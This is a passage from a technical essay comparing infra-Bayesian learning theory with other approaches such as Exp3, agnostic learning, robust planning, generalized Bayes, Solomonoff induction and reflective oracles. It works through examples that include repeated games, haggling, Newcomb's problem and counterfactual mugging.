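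The agent could also use idle time to find a faster version of a hypothesis. Suppose a short program predicts the weather but takes a day to run, and a much longer program gives the same answers in a second. Learning the long program from the weather alone would take a great many observations. An agent that had learned the short one could compare the two internally, become confident that they agree, and use the fast one from then on. It would still need partial hypotheses, because a complete description of what every program outputs is uncomputable and so can't be in its hypothesis class.

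However, an agent still has to evaluate the programs it names. If it could run its hypotheses but not look inside them, it could do little except run them one after another, and the exponential factor would return. To plan with a hypothesis, the agent has to see enough of its structure. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists several candidate languages that would allow this. One builds large decision processes out of parts that don't interact and out of slower and faster time scales, and an agent can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. Kosoy lists regret bounds and an infra-Bayesian version of this language as further work. At present, robust bandits have both a regret bound and a proven fast algorithm only with a short list of arms or with linear constraints on balls. A designer who knows a true and informative partial hypothesis may therefore have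 to replace it with a cruder one that fits one of these cases.

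## Predictors, copies and other agents

Realizability can fail when the environment contains something at least as complex as the learner. Kosoy and Pathak give two examples: another agent that runs similar source code, and one that can predict what the learner will do. Giving the learner more computing power doesn't help against a copy, because the copy gets it too.

### Opponents who are also learning

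Suppose Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin in every round. Alice wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each believes that the other always shows heads or always shows tails. Alice's natural reply is to copy Bob's first coin from the second round on, and Bob's is to show the opposite of Alice's first coin. Both replies depend on what the other player did, so neither is among the strategies the players consider. If both open with heads, Alice shows heads forever, Bob switches to tails, and Alice loses every later round.

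Adding the two replies to the class doesn't solve the problem. Every strategy in the larger class settles on one side from the second round on, so Alice can do well against all of them by waiting for Bob's second coin and copying it, but her strategy is outside the larger class.

Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem. A Bayesian player can learn to predict an opponent only if the player's prior gives some probability to the opponent's actual strategy, and a strategy that does well against a whole class may lie outside that class. *Fixed points in mortal population games* describes two relevant theorems. John Nachbar proved, loosely speaking, that if the set of strategies is rich enough, two players can't both predict each other and play the best reply to their predictions. Foster and Young proved that rational players in a repeated game with uncertain payoffs almost never learn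 each other's strategies. Kosoy and Pathak say that finding a general and natural class that contains its own learner is still an open problem, despite some progress with reflective oracles, an idealized device from another line of research.

Partial hypotheses solve part of the problem. Alice and Bob can both have a true hypothesis about each other, since the vacuous hypothesis is true of any opponent. In a game with known rules, a player with only this hypothesis can still guarantee a minimum score. One example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player who always defects gets at least 1 point a round against any opponent.

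Kosoy finds this result disappointing. In long repeated games, almost any division of payoffs that gives each player more than this minimum can be an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The guarantee therefore does little to narrow down which outcome two players will reach, and a player can achieve it by learning the rules of the game and nothing about the opponent.

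A more informative hypothesis can guarantee a higher payoff. Suppose Alice considers the hypothesis "whenever I have cooperated twice in a row, Bob cooperates next", which leaves the rest of Bob's behaviour open. If it is true, she can average 2 points by always cooperating, even if Bob's program is a thousand times longer than hers. She needs only this one reliable fact about Bob, but her hypothesis class has to include it.

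### Haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a 2024 post based on an idea of Kosoy's, studies what happens when all players learn in this way. Each player has a finite set of hypotheses about the others. A hypothesis is a small machine that uses its current state and the player's move to determine which moves the others might make, but assigns those moves no probabilities. The player picks a hypothesis that promises a high reward and follows the best policy for it. If the others make a move that the hypothesis rules out, the player tries another. The set always includes the vacuous hypothesis, so the player never runs out of hypotheses to try.

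The post proves that if some hypothesis in the set is true, the player's long-run average reward is at least the value of that hypothesis. The proof requires that the player can always return to a hypothesis's starting state, which excludes traps such as an opponent who responds to a single defection by defecting forever.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. The reward falls short of the promised value by at most

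(1 − γ) · 3 · |H| · N² · R,

where γ is the discount factor, |H| is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of states in any of them and R is the range of the rewards. With 100 hypotheses of up to ten states each and rewards from 0 to 3, a player has to plan about a million rounds ahead before the bound on the shortfall drops below 0.1.

The post's more interesting claims are conjectures. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players begin with hypotheses under which they can exploit each other, so both defect. The mutual defection contradicts these hypotheses, and the players gradually lower their demands. Two similar players should end up cooperating most of the time. This requires their priors to give enough weight to "password" hypotheses, under which the other player starts cooperating after a particular sequence of moves and continues for as long as the first player cooperates.

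If one player starts with far fewer ambitious hypotheses, they may give up early and defect forever, and both players then get 1 point a round. The post's conjecture for two players is that either play settles close to a Pareto-efficient outcome, where neither player can gain without the other losing, or one player gets only the guaranteed minimum.

With three players, haggling can stop at an outcome that is worse for everyone than another available one. In one of the post's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each demand 1, 2 or 3 points. They all get what they ask for if the demands are 3, 3 and 1, or 1, 1 and 3. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing. Any other combination gives everybody nothing. If all three start at 3 and lower their demands at a similar rate, Alice and Bob reach 2 together and stop there, so the players get 2, 2 and 0 instead of 3, 3 and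 1.

In a later review of the post, Kosoy wrote that the argument for convergence is informal and that there is "not even a rigorous conjecture at present". She has also said that haggling looks more like trial and error than like learning how another mind works. The only proven guarantee is for a player with a true hypothesis, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the vacuous hypothesis guarantees only 1 point a round. To be guaranteed 2, a player needs a hypothesis that implies a payoff of 2 and that the opponent's moves never contradict.

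An exact copy is an easier opponent. If Alice plays against a program with the same hypotheses, prior and random numbers, the two make the same move in every round. Their moves never contradict the hypothesis "the other player does what I do", and the best policy under that hypothesis is to cooperate for 2 points a round. If both copies have this hypothesis, they will end up cooperating even though neither has a model of the other's program.

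However, "the other player does what I do" is also a complete hypothesis, which a Bayesian could use just as well. Partial hypotheses have an advantage when the copies differ slightly. "The other player does what I do, except perhaps once in every ten rounds" doesn't specify whether or when the exceptions happen, but it still guarantees an average of at least 1.8 points a round for cooperating.

### Newcomb's problem

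Philosophers usually study predictors through Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1 and an opaque box. It can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put $10 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would one-box, and left it empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, two-boxing yields $1 more than one-boxing. But if the predictor is never wrong, one-boxers get $10 and two-boxers get $1.

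In 2021 Kosoy said on AXRP that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind. Ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty with them because its environments respond to the actions an agent has taken so far, whereas the predictor responds to the agent's policy. An exact model of the predictor might also have to include a model of the agent.

*Belief functions and decision theory*, one of the founding posts from 2020, uses a hypothesis that contains one environment for each policy the predictor might expect, and Murphy chooses among them. This avoids modelling how the predictor works, but it isn't enough by itself, because Murphy could leave the box empty for a one-boxer. The worst case would then be $0 for one-boxing and $1 for two-boxing, so the agent would two-box.

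The post therefore adds the "Nirvana trick". If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it goes to an imaginary state called Nirvana and receives infinite reward.

| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Agent two-boxes | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

Murphy therefore never chooses an environment with a wrong prediction. The agent compares 10 with 1 and one-boxes.

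Infinite rewards cause technical problems throughout the 2020 theory. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gets the same effect without them by removing the inconsistent branches. The predicted policy is part of the environment's state, and if the agent departs from it, the probability of that branch drops to zero. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so a missing branch adds no loss, and Murphy usually has no reason to choose a prediction that the agent will contradict.

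Newcomb's problem is a weak test of either encoding. The encoded problem is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one, as the same post points out. Kosoy notes that almost any reasonable reinforcement learner facing the problem repeatedly will learn to one-box, because one-boxing pays more on average.

Counterfactual mugging is harder. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Paying is the better policy because it earns an average of $4,950 a round. But an agent that has just seen heads loses $100 by paying and gets nothing back in that round. Kosoy says ordinary reinforcement learners fail at the repeated version.

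The fuzzy infra-Bayesian encoding gives the right answer. It assigns a loss of 0 to receiving $10,000, about 0.99 to no payment either way, and 1 to paying $100.

| | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Agent refuses | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the agent pays but the predictor expects refusal, the heads branch is removed because the agent's action there contradicts the prediction. Only the tails branch remains, with a loss of 0.495 (half of 0.99). The agent therefore prefers to pay. If inconsistent branches were kept, the worst-case loss would be 0.995 for paying and 0.99 for refusing, so the agent would refuse.

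### Pseudocausality and the transparent boxes

Kosoy claims that an infra-Bayesian learner converges to the best achievable reward in repeated problems of this kind if they are pseudocausal. A problem is pseudocausal if its outcome never depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero under its policy. Counterfactual mugging meets this condition because the agent sees heads half the time, so it regularly faces the decision that the predictor predicts.

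In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the first box holds $1, and the predictor puts $10 in the second if it expects the agent to leave the $1 behind on seeing the second box full. The best policy is to take only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, which earns $10. An agent that always takes both boxes gets $1. If the predictor is perfect, this agent never sees the second box full, yet its reward depends on what it would do if it did.

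The Nirvana trick fails here. Suppose the agent follows the best policy, but Murphy chooses an environment where the predictor expects it to two-box whether the box is full or empty. The box is empty, so the agent two-boxes and gets $1. This matches the prediction for an empty box, so the agent doesn't reach Nirvana. Both policies have a worst case of $1, so maximin can't choose between them.

*Belief functions and decision theory* explains that a perfect predictor causes this trouble when the agent gives something up in a good situation so that the situation will arise, as with the full box. A false prediction then keeps the agent out of that situation, so the agent can't prove the prediction wrong. The trouble doesn't occur when the agent accepts a loss in a bad situation so that the situation won't arise, because a false prediction puts the agent in that situation, where it can prove the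 prediction wrong.

A small chance of predictor error removes the problem. If the predictor gets the box wrong 1% of the time, an agent with the best policy will sometimes see a full box when the predictor expects it to two-box. It then one-boxes, contradicts the prediction and reaches Nirvana, so Murphy avoids that environment. The policy's worst case rises to $9.91, compared with $1.10 for always two-boxing.

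If inconsistent branches vanish instead of bringing infinite reward, a 1% chance of contradiction hardly deters Murphy in a single round. But if Murphy relies on the false prediction for 300 such rounds, only about 5% of the original probability is left, and the losses in the other 95% no longer count.

Kosoy thinks we shouldn't expect agents to succeed in the version with a perfect predictor. A learner that observes something a hypothesis rules out has to discard that hypothesis, so it can't follow that hypothesis's plan for responding to the observation. She suspects an impossibility theorem applies here. One critic replied that a good learning agent should succeed anyway. Kosoy's position seems reasonable for any predictor that sometimes makes mistakes, which presumably includes every real one, but it narrows her 2021 claim that the theory solves all the paradoxes.

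### Does the encoding do any work?

The same critic had a more basic objection, that the designer could just as well exclude unwanted cases by hand. The Nirvana trick gives those cases infinite reward, so maximin ignores them. On this view, infra-Bayesianism returns only what the designer put in, and the transparent boxes show this because the agent goes wrong when the trick excludes the wrong cases.

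Kosoy answered that the infinite reward isn't needed, because the inconsistent branches can have zero probability instead. Diffractor also found that the trick follows from the most obvious way of turning a hypothesis about the whole world into one about what the agent will observe.

Kosoy mainly answered that the critic had misunderstood what these problems test. Philosophers' decision theories assume that an agent already knows how its world works, in whatever form the theory requires. Kosoy wants to know what a learning agent will do if it meets such a problem repeatedly. Ordinary reinforcement learners do well in the original Newcomb problem but not in every repeated problem with a predictor. Aryal and colleagues cite a related theorem by Bell and colleagues, which shows that learners that estimate the value of each action may never reach the best policy when the environment responds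 to the policy itself. Kosoy wrote that an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward in the pseudocausal cases.

For a single Newcomb problem, the critic is right. Crossing out the two inconsistent cells leaves 10 and 1, and choosing the larger is trivial. Kosoy's reply is stronger for learning agents, because a class can contain hypotheses with a predictor alongside hypotheses without one, and a learner with low regret does well under whichever is true. But she was describing a standard that a learner should meet, and she acknowledged that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the full class of models that problems like counterfactual mugging require. A learner could try whole policies one by one, but she thought this missed the point, which is to exploit regularities.

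The theorems also assume that the right hypothesis is available. *Belief functions and decision theory* calls its treatment of these problems "cheating, in a sense", because it gives the agent the correct model and leaves open whether the agent could learn it. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* says that a learner with low regret must converge to one-boxing if its hypothesis space includes the model of Newcomb's problem.

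### The Newcomb experiment

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. If the box is full, the reward is 10 for one-boxing and 11 for two-boxing. If it is empty, the rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. The predictor reads the agent's policy and is right with probability a, which the experimenters varied from 0.5 to 1.

One-boxing brings 10 with probability a and otherwise nothing, so its expected reward is 10a. Two-boxing brings 1 if the predictor is right and 11 if it is wrong, so its expected reward is a + 11(1 − a) = 11 − 10a. The two are equal when

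10a = 11 − 10a,

which gives a = 0.55. At this accuracy, every policy earns an average of 5.5, including policies that choose at random. With an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 2. With an accuracy of 0.5, they earn 5 and 6.

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policy in several similar problems, some of which require the agent to randomize.

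The experiment confirms that the program computes the right answer, but it doesn't test learning. The agent's model contained the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and Aryal and colleagues say that there was nothing to learn. The model also fixed the chance of each outcome for every policy, so Murphy had nothing to decide. Any program that calculated expected rewards from the same model would have made the same choices.

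### Choosing the rule that links prediction to policy

These cases suggest that infra-Bayesianism moves the non-realizability problem into the choice of hypothesis sets more than it solves it, because the designer still has to decide which rules the agent will consider. The new requirement is much easier to meet, though. The agent needs a true rule for how the predictor's behaviour depends on the agent's policy, such as "the box is full if I am someone who one-boxes", rather than a copy of the predictor's program.

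Suppose an agent regularly faces 20 different situations, with two possible actions in each, so it has about a million deterministic policies. If the predictor could fill the box for any set of these policies and leave it empty for the rest, there would be 2 to the power of about a million possible rules. Appel and Kosoy's bound on estimation error, which was about 19 for a million hypotheses, would be about 727,000 for a class containing all these rules. If the designer assumes that the predictor looks at only one situation and fills the box for one of the two actions there, 40 rules are enough and the bound is about 9. But a predictor that looks at two situations at once may not follow any of those 40 rules.

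## Whether rival approaches avoid the same dependence

A predictor may break every rule on the designer's list, which raises the question of whether another theory of learning can do without such a list. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism can reply that none does, because every guarantee depends on something the designer chose in advance, and theories differ only in what the designer must choose and what is guaranteed as a result. This is largely right, but some rival theories require a choice that can't turn out to be false.

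### Why some choice is unavoidable

Suppose a learner uses any fixed method to predict 100 bits one at a time, and we record a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one. Anyone who knows the method can work out the bits from this record, so each of the 2^100 possible records belongs to exactly one sequence of bits. Records with 40 or fewer 1s make up 2.8% of the total. Every method therefore makes 40 or fewer mistakes on 2.8% of all sequences, and averages exactly 50 mistakes over all of them.

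Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. The designer can choose which sequences fall into the 2.8% but can't increase that share. Some methods can still be better than others, because almost all of the 2^100 sequences have no pattern, and hardly anybody expects the world to be patternless. But a method can do better than guessing only if the designer, knowingly or not, has favoured some sequences over others.

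When actions have consequences, the problem can arise with far fewer possibilities. In the trap example from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the first move leads to permanent reward or permanent loss. Even with only two environments in the class, no policy does well in both.

A theorist can respond by limiting the environments, as classical Bayesian theory does, or by lowering the benchmark, as adversarial bandit theory does. Kosoy describes the goal of bandit theory as a relatively "modest" one that avoids no-free-lunch theorems. Infra-Bayesianism both limits the environments and lowers the benchmark, since the environment has to fit some hypothesis in the class and the learner only has to match that hypothesis's worst-case value.

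### Competing with a fixed set of policies

Agnostic learning needs no assumption about the environment, but it has to limit the set of predictors or policies that the learner is compared with. If the set contained every way of predicting 100 bits, then on some sequence the learner would make at least 50 mistakes while one member of the set made none.

In simple prediction problems, assuming nothing about the environment weakens a learner's guarantee only modestly. Suppose a learner has a million predictors, one of which is always right. If it follows the majority of those that have not yet made a mistake, each of its own mistakes eliminates at least half of the remaining predictors, so it makes at most 19 mistakes. If none of the predictors is always right, a standard agnostic method makes at most about 2,600 more mistakes than the best predictor over a million rounds, which is far more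 than 19 but only about a quarter of a percent of the rounds.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak point to natural prediction problems that are easy when some predictor is perfect and intractable when none is. In one, the learner has to separate two kinds of points in a high-dimensional space with a flat boundary. A fast algorithm can find a perfect boundary if one exists, but if none does, no fast algorithm can reliably come close to the best boundary, under a plausible assumption about computational hardness.

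A reinforcement learning agent also gets less information than an ordinary predictor. It sees only the results of its own actions, whereas in ordinary prediction the right answer shows how every predictor in the set would have done. If an episode consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, an agent that decides at random will match all of a given policy's decisions about once in a million episodes. An agent that knew its environment had only a few states could combine what it learned about different steps in different episodes. An agnostic learner can't assume there are only a few states, so it may need about a million episodes to find the best policy. According to Kosoy and Pathak, only very simple problems have good bounds.

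Still, a set of policies can't be false, so the agnostic guarantee holds even if all the policies are poor, although it is then weak. An infra-Bayesian regret bound may guarantee nothing if every informative hypothesis in the class is false.

### Exp3 and the number of arms

Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, needs only a list of arms. It keeps a weight for each arm and chooses arms at random, favouring those with high weights. After each pull, it divides the reward by the probability it had given to that arm and raises the arm's weight accordingly. If it had a one-in-ten chance of pulling an arm and the reward is 0.5, it counts the reward as 5. The other nine times out of ten it counts 0, so its estimate is right on average. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret against the best fixed arm in hindsight is of order √(K · T), where K is the number of arms and T the number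 of rounds.

This bound also covers robust bandits with finitely many arms. In every round, Murphy's strategy determines a response to each arm the learner might pull, so every arm has an expected reward even though the learner sees the outcome of only one. The arm with the best worst case has an expected reward of at least V* in every round. The best arm in hindsight does at least as well over the whole run, so Exp3's average reward is at least V* minus a term of order √(K/T).

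Exp3 often does better than the infra-Bayesian guarantee. In the two-arm example where A's probability of paying averaged 0.65, the tight hypothesis guaranteed 0.55 and the loose one 0.5. Exp3 gets close to 0.65 without either hypothesis. When the list of arms is short, Exp3 therefore gives a stronger guarantee than infra-Bayesianism under weaker assumptions.

However, Exp3's benchmark doesn't account for how the environment reacts to earlier choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, defecting in any round earns Alice 1 point more than cooperating, whatever Bob does in that round, so Exp3 learns to defect. If Bob cooperates only after Alice has cooperated twice in a row, she ends up with about 1 point a round, although steady cooperation would have earned her 2. She still has almost no regret, because the comparison with "always cooperate" changes her moves but leaves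 Bob's as they were.

Alice could treat whole policies as arms and play each for a long stretch, but the number of arms grows very quickly with the number of situations. With K arms, the bound falls to a tenth of a point per round after about 100 · K rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. Ten arms would take about 1,000 rounds. An agent with 20 situations and two actions in each has about a million policies, so it would need about 100 million stretches of play. A related algorithm, Exp4, can share evidence between policies that recommend the same action, but only if the reward doesn't depend on earlier actions.

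Partial hypotheses help when there are too many arms to try. One of Kosoy's examples is a doctor who sets the doses of several medicines each month for a patient with three possible symptoms. Studies have established how the probability of symptom A depends on the doses, except for one unknown number that differs between patients. Symptom B is unpredictable and may depend on the patient's whole history. The probability of symptom C depends on the doses and on which of the other two symptoms are present, which adds four more unknown numbers.

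Six medicines with ten possible doses each give a million treatments. Exp3 would have to treat them as unrelated arms, while Kosoy's learner has to learn only five numbers. Its regret bound doesn't depend on the number of treatments, but the doctor has to trust the formulas from the studies. Even if they are right, a regret bound of order √T may be of little use to a single patient, who has fewer than 500 monthly appointments in 40 years.

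Adversarial methods can also handle infinitely many arms if each round's reward is a linear function of the arm's features. For ten features, a million rounds and rewards between −1 and 1, a bound that Kosoy quotes is about 0.13 points per round, including constants. The designer of such a method assumes that the reward varies regularly from arm to arm. Kosoy assumes only that the set of possible responses varies regularly and lets the adversary choose irregularly within it, but the resulting guarantee is relative to the lower benchmark.

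The finite-arm reduction has one exception. In a repeated game where each side has a few moves and the learner doesn't know the payoffs, Kosoy shows that regret can grow with the logarithm of T, the number of rounds, if there is a clear gap between the best strategy and its nearest rivals. Adversarial bandits have no such logarithmic bound. Over a million rounds, the logarithm of T is about 14 and its square root is 1,000, so knowing the structure of the game can greatly reduce regret even when there are few moves.

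### Planning for one fixed set

Engineers have long used robust Markov decision processes to plan for the worst case. In the usual version, as Aryal and colleagues describe it, the designer fixes the set of possible transition probabilities or rewards in advance. The planner is therefore like an infra-Bayesian agent with a single partial hypothesis.

A delivery robot can take a short route across a wet floor or a long route around it. The short route earns 10 points unless the robot slips, in which case it earns nothing, and the long route always earns 7.5. If the designer's hypothesis set allows a slip probability of up to 0.2, the short route has a worst-case expected score of 8 and the robot takes it. If the set allows up to 0.3, that score falls to 7 and the robot goes around.

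If the real probability is 0.05, the robot with the wider set gives up 2 points on every trip and never finds out, because it never crosses the floor. If the real probability is 0.5, the robot with the narrower set crosses every time and averages 5 points, when it could have had 7.5. Neither robot learns from its trips. An infra-Bayesian learner with a separate hypothesis for each upper limit, in steps of 0.05, would find the better route in both cases.

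A planner with a correct fixed set has its guarantee from the first trip, while a learner may slip several times before it learns what the floor is like. Designers often estimate the set from earlier data, but they then have to assume the floor hasn't changed since.

Another line of work fixes the credal set in advance but keeps a learner. It assumes a "smoothed adversary", which can't put too much probability on any one outcome. For example, if the baseline is 100 equally likely locations and the limit is ten times the baseline, no location can have a probability above 0.1, so the adversary can't keep choosing the exact spot where the learner is about to go wrong. Kosoy and Pathak note that the distributions meeting such a limit form a credal set. The limit makes online prediction about as easy as learning from random samples, and the learner is judged against the best hypothesis in hindsight,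 a harder standard than matching a worst-case value. But the designer has to know the limit in advance, whereas a robust bandit learner has to discover its credal sets.

### Slower Bayesian updating

Some statisticians keep complete hypotheses and change how fast the agent learns. In generalized Bayesian updating, the agent raises each hypothesis's likelihood (the probability of the observations under that hypothesis) to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary updating, and smaller values give each observation less weight.

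Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed why this can be necessary in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017). They fitted curves of varying complexity to simulated data, using a standard model that assumes all data points are equally noisy, but about half of the points lay exactly on the true curve and the rest were noisy. The true curve was among the candidates, so the model was wrong only about the noise. As the data accumulated, the Bayesian posterior put its weight on more and more complicated curves that predicted worse and worse. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data by checking how well hypotheses drawn from the posterior would have predicted each new point. It restored good predictions in their experiments.

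After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the agent with only the hypotheses 1/3 and 2/3 typically had odds of 1024 to 1 in favour of one false hypothesis over the other. With η = 0.1, the typical odds are only 2 to 1. But any fixed η only delays the overconfidence, and with η = 0.1 the typical odds are back at 1024 to 1 after 10,000 tosses. If η shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tosses, the odds exceed 4 to 1 in either direction only about 5% of the time. The agent then buys an overpriced ticket on about one toss in 20 and loses about half a cent per toss on average, instead of 10 cents.

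If the coin does land heads two-thirds of the time, the same agent learns much more slowly. After 100 tosses, its odds for the true hypothesis would typically be about 10 to 1, compared with several billion to one under ordinary updating.

Under suitable conditions, generalized Bayes predicts nearly as well as the best predictor in its class, even when every hypothesis in the class is false. Infra-Bayesianism has no comparable theorem for classes whose useful hypotheses are all slightly false. But the best complete hypothesis may still be a poor guide to action, and the slower updating in generalized Bayes can't add a hypothesis that leaves part of the world unspecified.

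### What Solomonoff induction learns

The theorem that Solomonoff induction learns the even-bits pattern is a special case of a result in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011). The result covers any computable rule that fixes some bits of a sequence and leaves the others free. If the sequence always obeys the rule, the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the correct value of the fixed bits approaches 1.

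One reason to expect this is that a program with an exception to the rule has to specify where the exception occurs, which makes the program longer and reduces its weight. But the free bits might themselves indicate where exceptions occur, as in the Morse code example, so Lattimore and colleagues had to show that this can't keep causing wrong predictions forever.

Lattimore and colleagues' theorem depends on rescaling the predictor's probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to 1. The raw probabilities add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Without rescaling, the predictor can fail on a sequence as simple as one where every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it.

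Their proof also relied on a result they had only from a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public version of that result and used a different proof, which also bounds the errors. If a program of k bits can check the pattern, the sum of the squared errors on the fixed bits, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most of order k⁴ · 2^(2k). Because this sum is finite, the errors approach zero. But the bound is enormous for a pattern with a 100-bit program. If a 100-bit program could compute the whole sequence, the unsquared errors would sum to at most about 70 plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the exponential bound for general patterns can be improved.

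The error bound is much better for classification. For example, a learner might have to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be extremely complicated, and it isn't clear what "realistic" would mean. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed limit on running time, the sum of the squared errors is at most of order k³, up to logarithmic factors. So a predictor built entirely from complete hypotheses can learn a simple rule about labels at a reasonable rate without a good model of the films.

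The 2011 question is still open for ordinary Solomonoff induction when the fixed bits are slightly noisy, so that the rule gives only their probabilities. Kusum (2026) settled it in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* for a variant that uses a more powerful idealized computer.

All these theorems about Solomonoff induction have two large limitations. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's probabilities exactly, whereas an agent can store "the even bits are 0" as a small partial hypothesis. The theorems also cover only prediction, and Matolcsi was unsure whether an agent that used Solomonoff induction to maximize reward would learn to avoid an action that is always worse, because it might keep taking the action in case it led to a large reward later.

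### Reflective oracles

Kusum's variant uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it themselves. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies, so any definite answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases like this. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

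With this device, a class of hypotheses can contain its own learner. The hypotheses of Kusum's predictor include every program with access to the oracle, and the predictor is one of those programs. An agent can therefore have exact hypotheses about other agents as complex as itself, which is what the grain-of-truth problem requires. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor used reflective oracles to build a class of strategies that contains all computable strategies and the best responses of Bayesian players who consider the whole class.

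Kusum proves that the predictor also learns partial hypotheses. Suppose a computable rule gives lower and upper limits for the probability that the next bit is 1, and the true probability always stays within them. The predictor's forecasts then approach the permitted interval with probability one. If the rule's description and a fixed overhead total 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500 over the infinite sequence.

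The proof compares the predictor with a copy that makes the same forecasts, except that it moves any forecast outside the interval to the nearest endpoint. With the oracle, this copy is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor's total error can exceed the copy's by only a fixed amount. If the predictor's forecasts kept falling outside the interval, the gap would grow without limit. The argument doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because its forecasts are too hard to compute for the copy to be one of its hypotheses.

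So a predictor with only complete hypotheses can learn from credal sets without Murphy. Kusum also shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, whether or not any partial hypothesis is true: if it makes infinitely many forecasts near 70%, about 70% of those bits are 1s. But calibration is a weak guarantee. A forecaster that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated on a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, even though it misses the pattern.

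But nobody can build the oracle. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses would eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody could tell when they had settled. All the agents in a game also need access to the same oracle, and a real opponent won't have one. Infra-Bayesianism requires much less here, because a single true rule about the opponent is enough for a guarantee.

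### Where infra-Bayesianism asks for less, and where for more

| Approach | Chosen in advance | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic learning | A set of predictors or policies | Nearly as good as the best of them, in any environment | Often needs far too much data in reinforcement learning |
| Exp3 | A list of arms | Nearly as good as the best fixed arm in hindsight | Slow with many arms; ignores reactions to earlier choices |
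| Robust planning | One set of possible environments | The best worst case from the first round, if the set is true | Doesn't learn |
| Generalized Bayes | Complete hypotheses, a prior and a way to set η | Close to the best hypothesis, under certain conditions | Slower learning; the best hypothesis may be poor |
| Solomonoff induction | A programming language | Learns every exact computable pattern | Uncomputable; prediction only |
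| Reflective oracles | A programming language and an oracle | Also learns noisy patterns and can model its equals | Uncomputable; other agents need the same oracle |
| Infra-Bayesianism | A class of partial hypotheses | The best worst-case value under any true one | May guarantee nothing if the useful ones are false; few fast algorithms |

Infra-Bayesianism has its clearest advantage when an agent has too many possible policies to try and its designer can state a few regularities that always hold. In that case, agnostic methods need too much data, and a Bayesian hypothesis class would have to describe the rest of the environment as well as those regularities. A robust planner would need the right uncertainty set from the start.

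When there are only a few actions and their effects don't carry over from one round to the next, infra-Bayesianism requires more than Exp3 and usually guarantees less. It also requires more when every regularity the designer can state is slightly false. An agnostic learner still has a guarantee in that case, and generalized Bayes may have one, but the general infra-Bayesian theorems cover only departures that are both small and rare. A designer should therefore ask whether it is easier to list some good policies or to state some exact truths about the environment. For a household robot, the truths may well be easier. For a trader in a market where every pattern has exceptions, a list of decent policies is probably safer, if it is short enough to test.

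## Who uses the framework, and what its small following shows

Exp3 and robust planning have been standard methods for about two decades. Infra-Bayesianism has a much smaller following, and most people who work on it came to it through AI alignment. Its small following could mean that the theory doesn't work as claimed, or only that few people have had time or reason to learn it.

### From forum posts to journals

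From 2020 to 2023, the work appeared mainly as posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Matolcsi, who has a background in pure mathematics, spent three and a half months studying it in a fellowship under Kosoy. In 2023 he reported that Kosoy had told him only three people fully understood the main sequence of posts. A commenter named Kosoy and Diffractor as two of them but did not know the third.

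Matolcsi advised newcomers to choose a problem they found important, try to build their own theory of it, and only then turn to Kosoy's. He expected most of them not to get far, but thought the attempt would teach them what infra-Bayesianism was for, and that a few might find a framework that made progress easier. He suggested that people interested in non-realizability spend less time working alone first, because he thought Kosoy's theory might offer real insights into that problem.

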